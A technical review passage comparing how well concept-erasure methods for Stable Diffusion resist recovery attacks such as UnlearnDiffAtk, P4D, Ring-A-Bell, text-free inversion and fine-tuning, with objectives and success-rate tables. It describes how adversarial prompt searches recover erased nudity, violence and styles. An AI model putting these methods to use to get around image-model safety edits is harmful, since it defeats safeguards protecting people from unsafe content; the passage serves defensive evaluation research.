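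The attack doesn't need the original model, although the main experiments used target pictures generated by the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Zhang and colleagues generated the targets with version 2.1 instead, the ASR against ESD hardly changed. It rose from 32% to 34% for Van Gogh, fell from 76% to 74% for nudity, and stayed at 60% for churches.

### P4D needs the original model as well

P4D, an attack that another group developed at about the same time, also searches for tokens but uses a different objective. In the report's notation, with $\theta^*$ for the original weights, Zhang and colleagues give it as

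$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c')\|_2^2\right]$$

P4D searches for a prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model respond as the original would to the forbidden prompt $c$. The search therefore has to run both models, and it took 51 minutes per Van Gogh prompt, compared with 39 minutes for UnlearnDiffAtk on the same type of graphics card.

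The two attacks had similar success rates in these experiments. UnlearnDiffAtk usually did slightly better, but P4D did better against UCE's Van Gogh model (98% to 94%) and Forget-Me-Not's church model (98% to 96%). P4D's results may depend heavily on who runs it. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) reprints another group's figures, in which P4D's success rate against Forget-Me-Not's Van Gogh model was only 4%. Zhang and colleagues got 54%, and the rate without any attack was 10%.

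### Four erasers of Van Gogh's style

For the style test, Zhang and colleagues used 50 prompts for pictures in Van Gogh's style and a classifier with 129 styles. The strict criterion requires Van Gogh to be the classifier's top prediction, while the looser one requires him to be in its top three. The ASR includes prompts that already produced an image classified as Van Gogh before the attack, so the recovered share here is the proportion of the remaining prompts on which the attack worked.

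| Eraser | First choice, before and after | Recovered share | First three, before and after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% → 32% | 31% | 16% → 76% | 71% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% → 56% | 51% | 32% → 90% | 85% |
| Ablating Concepts | 12% → 77% | 74% | 52% → 92% | 83% |
| UCE | 62% → 94% | 84% | 78% → 100% | 100% |

The 77% for Ablating Concepts can't be right, because with 50 prompts it would mean 38.5 successes. In the AdvUnlearn paper, Zhang and colleagues report 72%, which lowers the recovered share to 68%. They also report 36% for ESD, 52% for Forget-Me-Not and 96% for UCE, so the order stays the same. AdvUnlearn itself scores 2%. Even after this correction, Kolton and colleagues repeat the 77% figure, as do Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *VisualErase*.

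The gap between ESD and UCE is too large to be chance. The attack worked on 15 of the 49 prompts on which ESD's erasure had held, and on 16 of the 19 on which UCE's had held. The order of neighbouring methods in the ranking is less certain. With two fewer successes against UCE, its rate would have matched the 74% for Ablating Concepts. Under the looser criterion, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts swap places, and the range of success rates shrinks from 53 percentage points to 29.

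UCE's result is also weaker evidence about recovery than it seems. Xiang and colleagues report that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable Van Gogh for 76% of plain prompts and 96% of attacked ones. Applying the recovered-share formula to that model gives 83%, even though nothing had been erased from it. The attack evidently finds words that make pictures look more like Van Gogh's even when the style has not been erased. UCE had lowered the plain-prompt rate by only 14 percentage points, and its attacked rate of 94% is almost the same as the unedited model's.

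However, the AdvUnlearn paper lists the unedited model at 100%, without separate figures for plain and attacked prompts. If the plain rate was that high, UCE had erased more than Xiang and colleagues' figures suggest. Comparing the attacked models is safer. ESD's 32% is far below the unedited model's rate under either figure, so its edit clearly made the style harder to recover.

### The spread within cross-attention erasers

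To read the Van Gogh results as evidence about components, we need to know which ESD model Zhang and colleagues attacked, but they call it only "ESD". It was probably ESD-x, because Gandikota and colleagues recommend that variant for artists' styles and Zhang and colleagues followed their set-up for the style prompts. The paper doesn't confirm this.

If the ESD version was ESD-x, then ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not in its usual form all edited cross-attention. The recovered shares for these three methods range from 31% to 84%, so nearly the whole spread would lie among methods that edit the same part of the model. The Ablating Concepts result isn't evidence either way, because the paper doesn't specify which version the researchers attacked.

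Comparing UCE with MACE avoids the doubt about ESD. Both methods change only the key and value projections in cross-attention. For MACE, Xiang and colleagues report a rise from 4% to 56% under the same attack, which is a recovered share of 54%, 30 percentage points below UCE's. Something about the edits themselves must explain this gap, since the choice of matrices can't.

The strength of the erasure is one candidate. Xiang and colleagues also give results for RECE and SPM, two further erasers, and putting all seven methods in order of their baseline rates shows a rough pattern:

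| Eraser | Baseline rate | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 31% |
| MACE | 4% | 54% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 51% |
| Ablating Concepts | 12% | 68% (using the later 72%) |
| RECE | 18% | 56% |
| SPM | 42% | 79% |
| UCE | 62% | 84% |

Methods that erased less of the style to begin with also tended to lose more of that erasure under attack. This may be because a weak edit leaves many prompts close to the point where the style reappears, so a small change is enough to bring it back. The pattern is only a correlation across seven methods that differ in other ways. For example, MACE's images matched ordinary captions less well than the other methods' images did, so some of its resistance to the attack may come from general damage to the model.

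### Objects

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on models from which ESD or Forget-Me-Not had erased four object classes, using 50 prompts per class. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers checked that the unedited model could generate the object from them.

| Object | ESD, before and after | Recovered share | Forget-Me-Not, before and after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14% → 60% | 53% | 52% → 96% | 92% |
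| Parachute | 4% → 54% | 52% | 46% → 100% | 100% |
| Tench | 2% → 36% | 35% | 42% → 100% | 100% |
| Garbage truck | 2% → 24% | 22% | 40% → 98% | 97% |

ESD resisted the attack much better. This result would favour editing the denoiser outside cross-attention if the ESD variant was ESD-u, which Gandikota and colleagues used for objects, and if Forget-Me-Not edited cross-attention as usual. Neither condition is certain. The Forget-Me-Not models also still drew the objects they were supposed to have erased for 40% to 52% of plain prompts, so a stronger edit to the same layers might have done much better.

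The concept inversion study supports this doubt. Its Forget-Me-Not church model, edited outside cross-attention, resisted even a learned word. In the Forget-Me-Not church model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, a few added tokens recovered the concept on 22 of the 24 prompts where the erasure had held. The two models have little in common besides the name, so we can't use either result to judge Forget-Me-Not as a method, let alone the layers it edits.

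Recovery also depends on the object. ESD's recovered share was more than twice as high for churches as for garbage trucks, although the method and presumably the edited layers were the same. The results of a comparison of components that used only one object could therefore easily reflect the choice of object rather than the component.

### Nudity and other unsafe content

The nudity test used 142 prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The published version of the study (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the rates with and without the attack for ESD, Forget-Me-Not and the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which edits no weights. It also covers violence and illegal activity.

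| Eraser | Nudity, before and after | Recovered share | Violence, before and after | Recovered share | Illegal activity, before and after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% → 76% | 70% | 27% → 81% | 74% | 31% → 85% | 78% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 88% → 98% | 82% | 43% → 84% | 72% | 33% → 87% | 80% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 33% → 82% | 74% | 23% → 63% | 51% | 28% → 83% | 76% |

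ESD had the lowest recovered share for nudity, but only by four percentage points over Safe Latent Diffusion. For violence, Safe Latent Diffusion had the lowest share by a wide margin. These results don't fit well with a simple claim that changing the weights makes erasure harder to undo, at least under this attack. The 82% for Forget-Me-Not comes from only 17 prompts, because the model still produced nudity for the other 125 without an attack.

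Zhang and colleagues also tested ESD with random words instead of optimised ones, allowing as many tries as the attack has optimisation steps. The random words raised the nudity rate from 20% to 58%, about two thirds of the increase that UnlearnDiffAtk achieved. So for many prompts the attacker doesn't need to optimise the words, and almost any change to the wording may work if they can try often enough. This fits the input-filtering hypothesis.

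The optimised words seem to be partly specific to the model they came from. Words optimised against ESD helped recover nudity from ESD, but when Zhang and colleagues used them on Forget-Me-Not, the nudity rate was 82%, lower than the 88% from plain prompts. The rate may have been lower because the words pulled some of the pictures away from the original subject.

These nudity rates also depend on the detector, NudeNet. Xiang and colleagues found that it often flags pictures that are censored or not explicit, so they used a vision-language model to judge whether explicit nudity was recognisable. By this stricter test, ESD's nudity rate was only 5.6% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 2.5% without an attack. The unedited model's rate under the attack was only 40%. NudeNet's 76% and the stricter test's 5.6% can't both be good estimates of how often ESD produces explicit images. Some of NudeNet's detections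 may be real traces of the concept, such as bare shoulders or a partly covered body, but they're weaker evidence that explicit nudity survived.

### Whether newer prompt searches keep the same order

The order does hold for Van Gogh under ReLAPSe. Kolton and colleagues train a language model to rewrite prompts, and reward it when a rewrite lowers the erased model's denoising error compared with an empty prompt. This reward is close to UnlearnDiffAtk's objective, but ReLAPSe can replace the whole prompt. Its success rate was 44% against ESD, 68% against Forget-Me-Not, 74% against Ablating Concepts and 96% against UCE. For nudity the rates barely differed, at 99% to 100% against ESD, Forget-Me-Not, SPM and UCE.

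BEAP also leaves little difference between erasers for nudity, though it wasn't tested on Van Gogh's style. This attack, from *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model that receives only scores for the erased model's pictures and has no access to its weights. BEAP's success rate was 95% to 99% against all five erasers. In the same study, the researchers' own run of UnlearnDiffAtk ranged from 22% against MACE to 70% against Receler, a method that adds small trained modules to cross-attention. BEAP can request up to 100 pictures per prompt and uses a nudity detector to guide the search, so part of its success may come from trying many times. The unedited model showed nudity for only 50% of the plain prompts, and Komaei Koma and colleagues don't report BEAP's success rate on that model.

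The ranking of erasers on Van Gogh's style also depends on the attack. ESD was the hardest of the four for UnlearnDiffAtk to break. But Kolton and colleagues reprint results for ZIUM, another prompt attack, which reached 86% against ESD and only 68% against Forget-Me-Not, even though Forget-Me-Not had left five times as much of the style in place before the attack.

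## Ring-A-Bell: prompts prepared without access to the erased model

Ring-A-Bell needs only a standard text encoder to find its prompts, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk needs the erased model's weights. An attacker can therefore prepare Ring-A-Bell prompts in advance and try them on any model. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, and researchers still use it. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026), for example, includes it as a black-box attack, meaning one that doesn't use the target model's internals.

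Because the search doesn't use the erased model, it can't fit prompts to peculiarities of the edit. When the attack succeeds, the prompt most likely triggers the concept in a way that also worked in the original model and that the erasure didn't block.

### Searching with the text encoder alone

The attack starts from pairs of prompts that are almost identical, except that one contains the concept and the other doesn't. For Van Gogh's style, a pair could be the description of a landscape with and without the artist's name. Subtracting one encoded prompt from the other leaves roughly what the concept adds, and averaging over many pairs cancels most of what belongs to a particular scene:

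$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\tau(P_i^{+}) - \tau(P_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder, $P_i^{+}$ and $P_i^{-}$ are the prompts with and without the concept, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The attacker then adds this direction to the encoding of a starting prompt $P$ and looks for words whose own encoding lies close to the result:

$$\hat{P} = \arg\min_{P'} \left\| \tau(P') - \big(\tau(P) + s\,\hat{c}\big)\right\|_2^2$$

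The number $s$ sets how strongly to add the concept, and $P'$ must consist of real tokens. Hsu and colleagues search for $P'$ with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters a pool of candidate prompts and keeps the closest ones. Neither formula contains a denoiser or an image.

The search replaces the whole prompt instead of adding to it. Hsu and colleagues wanted to test whether erasers miss words that the encoder associates with a concept only indirectly. But the search evidently often picks explicit words too, since three online image services blocked nearly all the nudity prompts until the researchers edited them. A successful prompt therefore doesn't always reveal an indirect association.

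### Two measures of the nudity results

For nudity, Hsu and colleagues used 95 prompts from I2P and generated one image per prompt. They counted an image only if NudeNet found one of a few specific exposed body parts. These are the rates without a safety filter on the finished images:

| Model | Baseline rate | ASR | Rise in percentage points | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.63% | 35.79% | 23.2 | 27% |
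| Forget-Me-Not | 37.89% | 68.42% | 30.5 | 49% |
| Ablating Concepts | 58.95% | 89.47% | 30.5 | 74% |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 52.63% | 93.68% | 41.1 | 87% |

The ESD model produced nudity for 12 of the 95 plain prompts and 34 of the attacked ones. That is a net gain of 22 images, or 27% of the 83 prompts that had not produced nudity in their plain form. Forget-Me-Not went from 36 images to 65, a gain of 29 out of a possible 59, or 49%. Ablating Concepts went from 56 to 85, also a gain of 29, but out of a possible 39, or 74%.

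Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts have the same rise in percentage points but very different recovered shares. The rise is the gain divided by all 95 prompts, including those that already gave a nude image and couldn't add to the gain. When a model's baseline rate is high, the rate has little room to rise, so the model looks more robust than it is.

The unedited model gave no nudity for 45 of the 95 plain prompts, so the recovered share is again calculated against too high a maximum. Ablating Concepts produced slightly more nude images than the unedited model, so there was no measurable erasure for the attack to undo, and its 74% shows how these prompts affect a more or less intact model. Hsu and colleagues say that neither Ablating Concepts nor Forget-Me-Not removed nudity or violence effectively, and that they included both for completeness.

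A high baseline rate indicates weak erasure but doesn't measure how well the edit resists an attack. On plain prompts, Forget-Me-Not produced 36 nude images and the unedited model produced 50, a reduction of 28%. On the attacked prompts, the counts were 65 and 89, a reduction of 27%, so the attack barely weakened the edit. Forget-Me-Not's ASR is high because the edit was weak from the start and because the attacked prompts bring out more nudity in any model. ESD's reduction fell from 76% to 62%, a larger loss than Forget-Me-Not's, but ESD still suppressed far more nudity.

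The attack seems to work because it adds the averaged direction. QF-Attack, an earlier method that also uses only a text encoder, steers the prompt away from chosen words, such as those for clothing. Its success rate against ESD was 6.32%, compared with 12.63% for plain prompts. SneakyPrompt, which looks for words that get past a safety filter, also reached 12.63%.

The comparison with P4D is harder to interpret. P4D reached only 21.05% against ESD when the researchers counted specific body parts, but under a looser definition of nudity it outperformed Ring-A-Bell, 66.31% to 55.79%. However, Ring-A-Bell's figures under the looser definition match those that Hsu and colleagues report elsewhere for three combined runs, to two decimal places and for all five models. The comparison under that definition may therefore be between one run of P4D and three of Ring-A-Bell.

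### Three tries per prompt

For the combined version, Hsu and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell with three settings and counted a success if any of the three prompts produced the concept. The success rate for nudity rose to 55.79% for ESD, 94.74% for Forget-Me-Not and 96.84% for Ablating Concepts.

The plain prompts got only one try each, so their rates aren't a fair baseline for these figures. With three tries and fresh starting noise each time, plain prompts could have produced nudity from the ESD model in 13% to 33% of cases, depending on whether the same prompts kept succeeding. ESD's recovered share is 49% with the lower baseline and 34% with the higher one, so part of the jump from 27% could come from the extra tries.

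### Violence, and the two versions of ESD

The violence test used 250 prompts and Q16, a classifier that flags inappropriate images in general.

| Model | Baseline rate | ASR, one run | Recovered share | ASR, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 42.4% | 54.0% | 20% | 86.0% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 50.4% | 79.6% | 59% | 98.8% |
| Ablating Concepts | 62.0% | 97.6% | 94% | 100% |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 60.4% | 96.4% | 91% | 99.6% |

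ESD had erased much less violence than nudity, but a single run recovered a smaller share of the erased violence. This is another reason not to treat a high baseline as a sign of low resistance. The 20% is not very stable, though, because ESD's ASR varied between 54% and 66% depending on which kinds of violence the prompt pairs described. QF-Attack, which had failed on nudity, did slightly better than Ring-A-Bell on violence, at 56%.

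Hsu and colleagues probably edited different layers in the two ESD models. They write that, for nudity and violence, they trained "the non-cross-attention and cross-attention parameters", with erasure strengths of 1 and 3 "respectively". This most naturally means that they used ESD-u at strength 1 for nudity and ESD-x at strength 3 for violence, which fits Gandikota and colleagues' advice to use ESD-u for nudity. But it could also mean that they trained both sets of layers in both models. Both would then be full-denoiser erasers, and we could not use the results to judge either set of layers alone.

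If the first reading is right, the nudity test compares a method that edits outside cross-attention with Forget-Me-Not, which normally edits cross-attention. The recovered shares, 27% and 49% respectively, would then fit the idea that concepts are harder to recover after edits outside cross-attention. However, the two methods also use different losses, and Forget-Me-Not barely erased nudity in the first place.

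The violence test would compare two cross-attention erasers, and their recovered shares differ by 39 percentage points (20% and 59%). This larger gap between methods that edit the same part makes it hard to attribute the 22-point gap for nudity to location. Comparing ESD's nudity and violence results doesn't isolate the effect of location either, because the erasure strength, concept, prompts and detector changed along with the layers. The study has no matched comparison of ESD-x and ESD-u.

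### Objects, and results from other studies

Objects give a cleaner test, because Ring-A-Bell doesn't make the unedited model draw them more often. *M-ErasureBench* tested ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, and found that unedited Stable Diffusion drew the object for 96.1% of plain prompts and 95.0% of Ring-A-Bell prompts. If an erased model draws the object more often with Ring-A-Bell prompts than with plain ones, we can be fairly confident that the attack got around the erasure.

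ESD's rate rose from 26.5% to 66.7%, a recovered share of 55%, and UCE's rose from 18.5% to 36.9%, a recovered share of 23%. Receler's barely changed, from 15.0% to 14.8%. UCE resisted these prompts better than ESD did, although it had done worst of four methods when UnlearnDiffAtk targeted Van Gogh's style. Receler, which was trained against adversarial prompts, leaves the text encoder unchanged and adds modules to cross-attention, where the prompt enters the denoiser. An edit there can evidently withstand Ring-A-Bell's prompts.

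Figures from one study don't hold in others. For nudity, Ring-A-Bell's attack success rate against ESD is 13.92% in *EraseFlow* (2025), 26.17% in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) and 47.02% in *Uni-AdaVD* (2026). The rates against UCE in the same studies are 10.12%, 21.50% and 71.93%, so UCE resists the attack better than ESD in the first two and much worse in the third. Models that share a name often differ between studies, and the prompt sets and detectors can also vary.

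### When the erased model has a different text encoder

Ring-A-Bell selects prompt words that the standard text encoder turns into vectors close to a target. Erasers such as ESD and UCE edit the denoiser and leave that encoder unchanged, so the edited denoiser receives exactly the vectors the attacker planned. The attack tests whether the denoiser still generates the concept from those vectors.

A text-encoder eraser replaces $\tau$ with an edited encoder $\tau'$. The same words now produce $\tau'(\hat{P})$, which may be far from the target, even though the denoiser hasn't changed and could probably still draw the concept if it received the target vectors. A low ASR could mean either that no words lead to the concept through the new encoder, or that other words do but the search couldn't find them because it measured distances with the old encoder. A test built on the standard encoder may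 therefore underestimate how vulnerable such a model is.

Small differences between encoders don't seem to matter much. Hsu and colleagues note that the models they tested used different versions of CLIP and still produced similar images from the same prompts. But those encoders all represent the concept normally, whereas an eraser that edits the encoder changes the representation the attack targets.

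AdvUnlearn edits only the text encoder, and its results are what one would expect from a mismatch. In *BARRIER* (2026), its nudity rate was 0.00% under Ring-A-Bell and 3.40% under UnlearnDiffAtk, but 66.31% under concept inversion, which learns a word embedding using the erased model itself. The gap between Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk was wider in *Uni-AdaVD* (1.05% and 20.42%) and *EraseFlow* (1.20% and 16.94%). *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) had already warned that researchers mostly tested robust erasers against text-prompt attacks, and that AdvUnlearn remained vulnerable to concept inversion.

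These gaps don't prove that the mismatch caused them, however. SalUn edits the denoiser and leaves the encoder unchanged, yet in *Uni-AdaVD* its rate also rose from 0.70% under Ring-A-Bell to 11.27% under UnlearnDiffAtk. For the same two attacks on MACE, another denoiser edit, *EraseFlow* reports 8.8% and 72.81%. An attack with access to the erased model has an advantage whichever part was edited. Concept inversion, unlike a word search, also isn't limited to real words, so its 66% reflects both that freedom and the use of the right encoder.

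Giving Ring-A-Bell access to the erased model should separate these explanations. Farashah and colleagues tried this on models from which they had erased ten celebrities, using what they describe as a variant with full model access. The rates were 0.0% for AdvUnlearn and 0.8% to 1.2% for two other text-encoder erasers, compared with 8.4% for UCE and 16.0% for ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk, which always runs its candidate words through the erased model's own encoder, succeeded on 6% of images against AdvUnlearn and 92% against ESD, though with only 50 images per model. If the Ring-A-Bell variant also used each model's own encoder, a mismatch between encoders can't be the only reason that text-encoder erasers do well.

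That version of the test could still be too easy to pass. *TEA*, the method Farashah and colleagues propose, trains the encoder to produce indistinguishable vectors for prompts with and without the concept. If the attacker computes $\hat{c}$ with such an encoder, the subtraction leaves a vector close to zero, so the search has almost no direction to follow. A fairer test would take the target from the original encoder, because the unchanged denoiser still responds to it, and use the edited encoder only to find words that come close to that target.

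## Cross-attention against the rest of the denoiser

A few experiments keep the training objective fixed and change only which weights are trained. The oldest compare ESD-x with ESD-u. In 2024, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* reported nudity in 10.91% of images from the unedited model, 5.83% from ESD-x and 2.36% from ESD-u.

Those images came from ordinary prompts, not attacks. The evidence on recovery is newer, and the results depend on what the attacker can change. Edits outside cross-attention resist recovery at least as well as edits to cross-attention when the attacker controls only the model's inputs, but further training seems to undo them sooner.

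### Six sets of weights, one objective

Xiang and colleagues used their method, VisualErase, to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 six times, updating different weights each time. VisualErase trains the denoiser to turn noisy pictures in the style into realistic versions of the same scenes, both with the prompt and with an empty one. Another term in the objective protects other images. The researchers then attacked each model with UnlearnDiffAtk and TINA+, a form of text-free inversion.

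| Weights trained | Trainable weights (millions) | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, text-free inversion | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 0 | 96% | 76% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| Cross-attention, keys and values only | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 | 26.1 |
| Cross-attention, all four projections | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 | 26.7 |
| Self-attention | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 | 26.6 |
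| All attention layers | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 | 26.5 |

All six edits resist adversarial words. With 50 cases per attack, the 6% for self-attention is three successes, so the differences in that column could easily be chance. Even the edit to keys and values let only one prompt through. UCE and MACE change the same matrices but did far worse against UnlearnDiffAtk. An eraser can therefore block this attack without editing more of the model than UCE and MACE do, although the edit to keys and values also did the most damage to general image quality.

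Text-free inversion separates the models much more clearly. After the edit to keys and values, it recovered the style in 23 of 50 cases, which is about 60% of its success rate on the unedited model. It succeeded at most once against the other five edits.

Training the query and output projections as well as the keys and values cut the rate from 46% to 2%. All of these projections are part of cross-attention, so the result doesn't depend only on whether an edit is inside cross-attention. With an empty prompt, the keys and values are the same for every picture, so editing them can only replace one fixed set with another. The query and output projections handle the image, so training them gives the layer more ways to react to signs of the style in the picture. This is probably why the larger edit worked, but it also had more than twice as many trainable weights, and the smaller edit might have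 done better with longer training.

The case for editing outside cross-attention is stronger on image quality. Self-attention has about as many weights as cross-attention, yet the self-attention edit left FID at 14.2, compared with 17.4 for the full cross-attention edit and 14.0 for the unedited model. One likely reason is that the sampler uses the empty-prompt prediction at every step, so a cross-attention edit that shifts this prediction regardless of the image's content changes every picture. Self-attention layers work on image features, so editing them can change how the model handles swirling brushwork without affecting a photograph of a kitchen. The four edits that include layers outside cross-attention are within 0.5 FID points of each other, too close to rank.

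Xiang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of attention complement each other, since only the self-attention edit resisted every text-free attempt and only the full cross-attention edit resisted every adversarial prompt. Editing both kinds together resisted all attacks of both types. However, the argument that an eraser needs both rests on four successful attacks out of 200, and zero successes in 50 cases is also compatible with a true success rate of around 6%.

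The training objective mattered at least as much as which layers were edited. When Xiang and colleagues trained all the attention layers using only the part of the objective that includes the prompt, text-free inversion recovered the style in 66% of cases. Adding the empty-prompt part reduced this to zero. ESD's loss also covers only the concept's name, so these results don't suggest that ESD-u would block text-free inversion just because it edits the right layers.

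### Nudity and the layers outside attention

The same study includes a smaller comparison for nudity, with text-free inversion as the only attack and no model whose edits were limited to cross-attention. None of the models compared produced explicit nudity from plain prompts.

| Weights trained | Trainable weights (millions) | ASR, text-free inversion | FID | CLIP score (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
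| All attention layers | 93.5 | 6.8% | 15.5 | 26.8 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 0.8% | 16.7 | 26.3 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0.8% | 16.3 | 26.4 |
| Selected tenth of the weights outside cross-attention | 81.5 | 0.0% | 15.5 | 26.6 |

Editing all the attention layers was enough for Van Gogh's style, but for nudity it left eight successful attacks out of 118, compared with one for the edit outside cross-attention. Both edits include self-attention, and the second mainly adds the residual blocks and feed-forward layers, so nudity seems to depend more on those than Van Gogh's style does. Xiang and colleagues suggest that nudity varies more in pose, anatomy and composition, and that an edit limited to attention can't cover all of that variation.

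This time the broader edit did more damage. To limit the damage, the researchers measured the size of the objective's gradient on each weight outside cross-attention and trained only the tenth with the largest gradients. That model had fewer trainable weights than the all-attention model and the same FID, and text-free inversion never succeeded against it. So the number of weights doesn't explain the difference. Choosing them well evidently helps, though the researchers picked this setting from the same comparison they report.

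The zero comes from Xiang and colleagues' stricter test for nudity. NudeNet flagged 19.5% of cases for the same model under the same attack.

### Editing self-attention after cross-attention

AVCE, the method in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (October 2026), also edits both cross-attention and self-attention. The paper argues that cutting the link from word to concept leaves visual patterns in the self-attention layers that can still help rebuild the concept.

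The first edit rewrites the cross-attention projections so that the concept's name produces roughly the response to an empty prompt. The second edit has to find the concept without a word to point to it. AVCE runs the model once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt, and compares the cross-attention outputs at each image position. Large differences mark where the model is drawing the concept. Averaging the self-attention inputs, with more weight on those positions, gives a vector $v$ that stands for the concept's visual features in that layer. AVCE then shrinks the layer's response to it:

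$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,(I + \kappa\,\Sigma)^{-1}$$

Here $W$ is a key or value matrix in self-attention, $\kappa$ sets the strength, and $\Sigma$ collects the vectors for all the erased concepts. With a single concept, $\Sigma = vv^T$, and the formula divides the layer's response to $v$ by $1 + \kappa\|v\|^2$. The layer's response to features at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

AVCE then runs a short round of training that alternates between cross-attention and self-attention. When training self-attention, it temporarily restores the original cross-attention weights and teaches the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt. In principle, the self-attention edit should then hold even if someone undid the cross-attention edit.

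The main test used Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the 1.x models, and erased ten kinds of objects at once. AVCE reduced the share of plain prompts that produced the objects from 87.2% to 8.2%. UnlearnDiffAtk reached an ASR of 16.7% against AVCE, compared with 73.8% against STEREO, an eraser trained against learned words. Most of that gap comes from ordinary erasure, because STEREO still produced the objects for 72.2% of plain prompts. The recovered share under UnlearnDiffAtk is about 9% for AVCE and 6% for STEREO. Under P4D, it is 10% for AVCE and 30% for STEREO.

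The evidence for AVCE is stronger in an audit that doesn't use text. The audit takes an image of the object from the original model, partially noises it, and has the erased model denoise it with an empty prompt. A classifier's average confidence that the object was still there was 0.18 for AVCE and 0.62 for STEREO, the best of the other methods. The audit's second score is harder to use because the paper defines it as similarity to the original image but counts high similarity as successful erasure.

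The paper doesn't report results for a model with only the cross-attention edit or only the self-attention edit, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Training already produces a version with the original cross-attention weights, and attacking that version would have directly tested what the self-attention edit does. For now, the VisualErase comparison is the better evidence that editing self-attention helps.

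### When ordinary training brings the concept back

The order changes when someone trains the erased model further. People often do this to adapt a published image generator to their own pictures. It isn't a recovery attack in the sense used so far, and they may have no interest in the erased concept.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, showed that training an erased model on other subjects can revive the erased concept, and introduced the test that later work uses. They train the model in ten stages, each with 50 pictures of a new subject, starting with subjects close to the erased concept. For golf balls, the subjects run from golf clubs to piano keyboards. Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, generates the pictures, and a classifier removes any that contain the erased concept. This makes it harder for the model to relearn the concept from the pictures,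 though the classifier could miss a ball lying in the grass.

In April 2026, Aladawi, Alam and Karray ran this kind of test on both ESD variants in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They count a concept as revived when a classifier finds it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the original model's. All four models started at about 5%.

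| Erased concept | Eraser | Stage at which it revived | Highest classifier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 1 | 75.0% |
| Golf ball | ESD-x | 4 | 55.0% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD-u | 6 | 71.4% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD-x | Never | 19% |

ESD-u lost the golf ball after 50 training images and ESD-x after 200, a fourfold difference. (One caption in the paper seems to count from a stage zero that already includes 50 images, which would make the counts 100 and 250.) Aladawi and colleagues mention the fourfold difference while discussing Van Gogh, where it doesn't apply because ESD-x never lost the style. Both counts are for the golf ball, though, and ESD-x lasted longer than ESD-u on both concepts.

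The exact stages are less reliable. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), ESD-u's erasure of golf balls failed at stage 4 and its erasure of Van Gogh's style failed at stage 5. ESD-x's erasure of golf balls also failed at stage 4 in the 2026 tests, so on golf balls the two groups' results for ESD-u differ as much as the 2026 results for ESD-u and ESD-x. The 2026 rates for golf balls are also nearly all multiples of 5%, which suggests a small set of test images.

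The two studies disagree even more about UCE. Aladawi and colleagues found that it kept Van Gogh's style erased but failed to erase the golf ball, which still appeared in 80% of images. George and colleagues' UCE model started at 1% for golf balls and reached only 11% after all ten stages, while their Van Gogh model never got below the 30% threshold. They had UCE replace golf balls with "outdoor activity". If Aladawi and colleagues used a different replacement, that could explain the disagreement about golf balls.

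### Testing the explanation

Aladawi and colleagues say ESD-u is weak because ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u edited, and so can reverse the edit directly. ESD-x cut a precise link between text and image, which they think takes more focused training to restore.

A few pages later they argue nearly the opposite. Their proposed defence against revival delayed the golf ball's return from stage 1 to stage 4 in ESD-u but had no effect in ESD-x, where it returned at stage 4 under every setting. They say this is because ESD-x left the visual knowledge intact, so training "needs only to restore this mapping", which takes less change than the defence can prevent. The two arguments conflict unless something else explains why restoring the link is harder in one case and easier in the other.

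The claim about shared weights is also doubtful. Fine-tuning the whole denoiser changes cross-attention too, so ESD-x's weights would be just as exposed as ESD-u's. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tests the claim more directly by erasing concepts with UCE and then fine-tuning only the cross-attention layers, which contain every weight that UCE edited. If access to the edited weights were enough, the concepts should have come back quickly, but they returned only slightly, about as much as after fine-tuning the whole model.

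A better explanation may lie in what each layer takes as input. Suppose a training prompt contains a token with the vector $c$. One step of gradient descent changes a key or value matrix by $\Delta W = -\lambda\, g\,c^T$, where $g$ is the error signal at the layer's output and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The effect on the erased concept's vector $c_e$ is then

$$\Delta W c_e = -\lambda\, g\,(c^T c_e)$$

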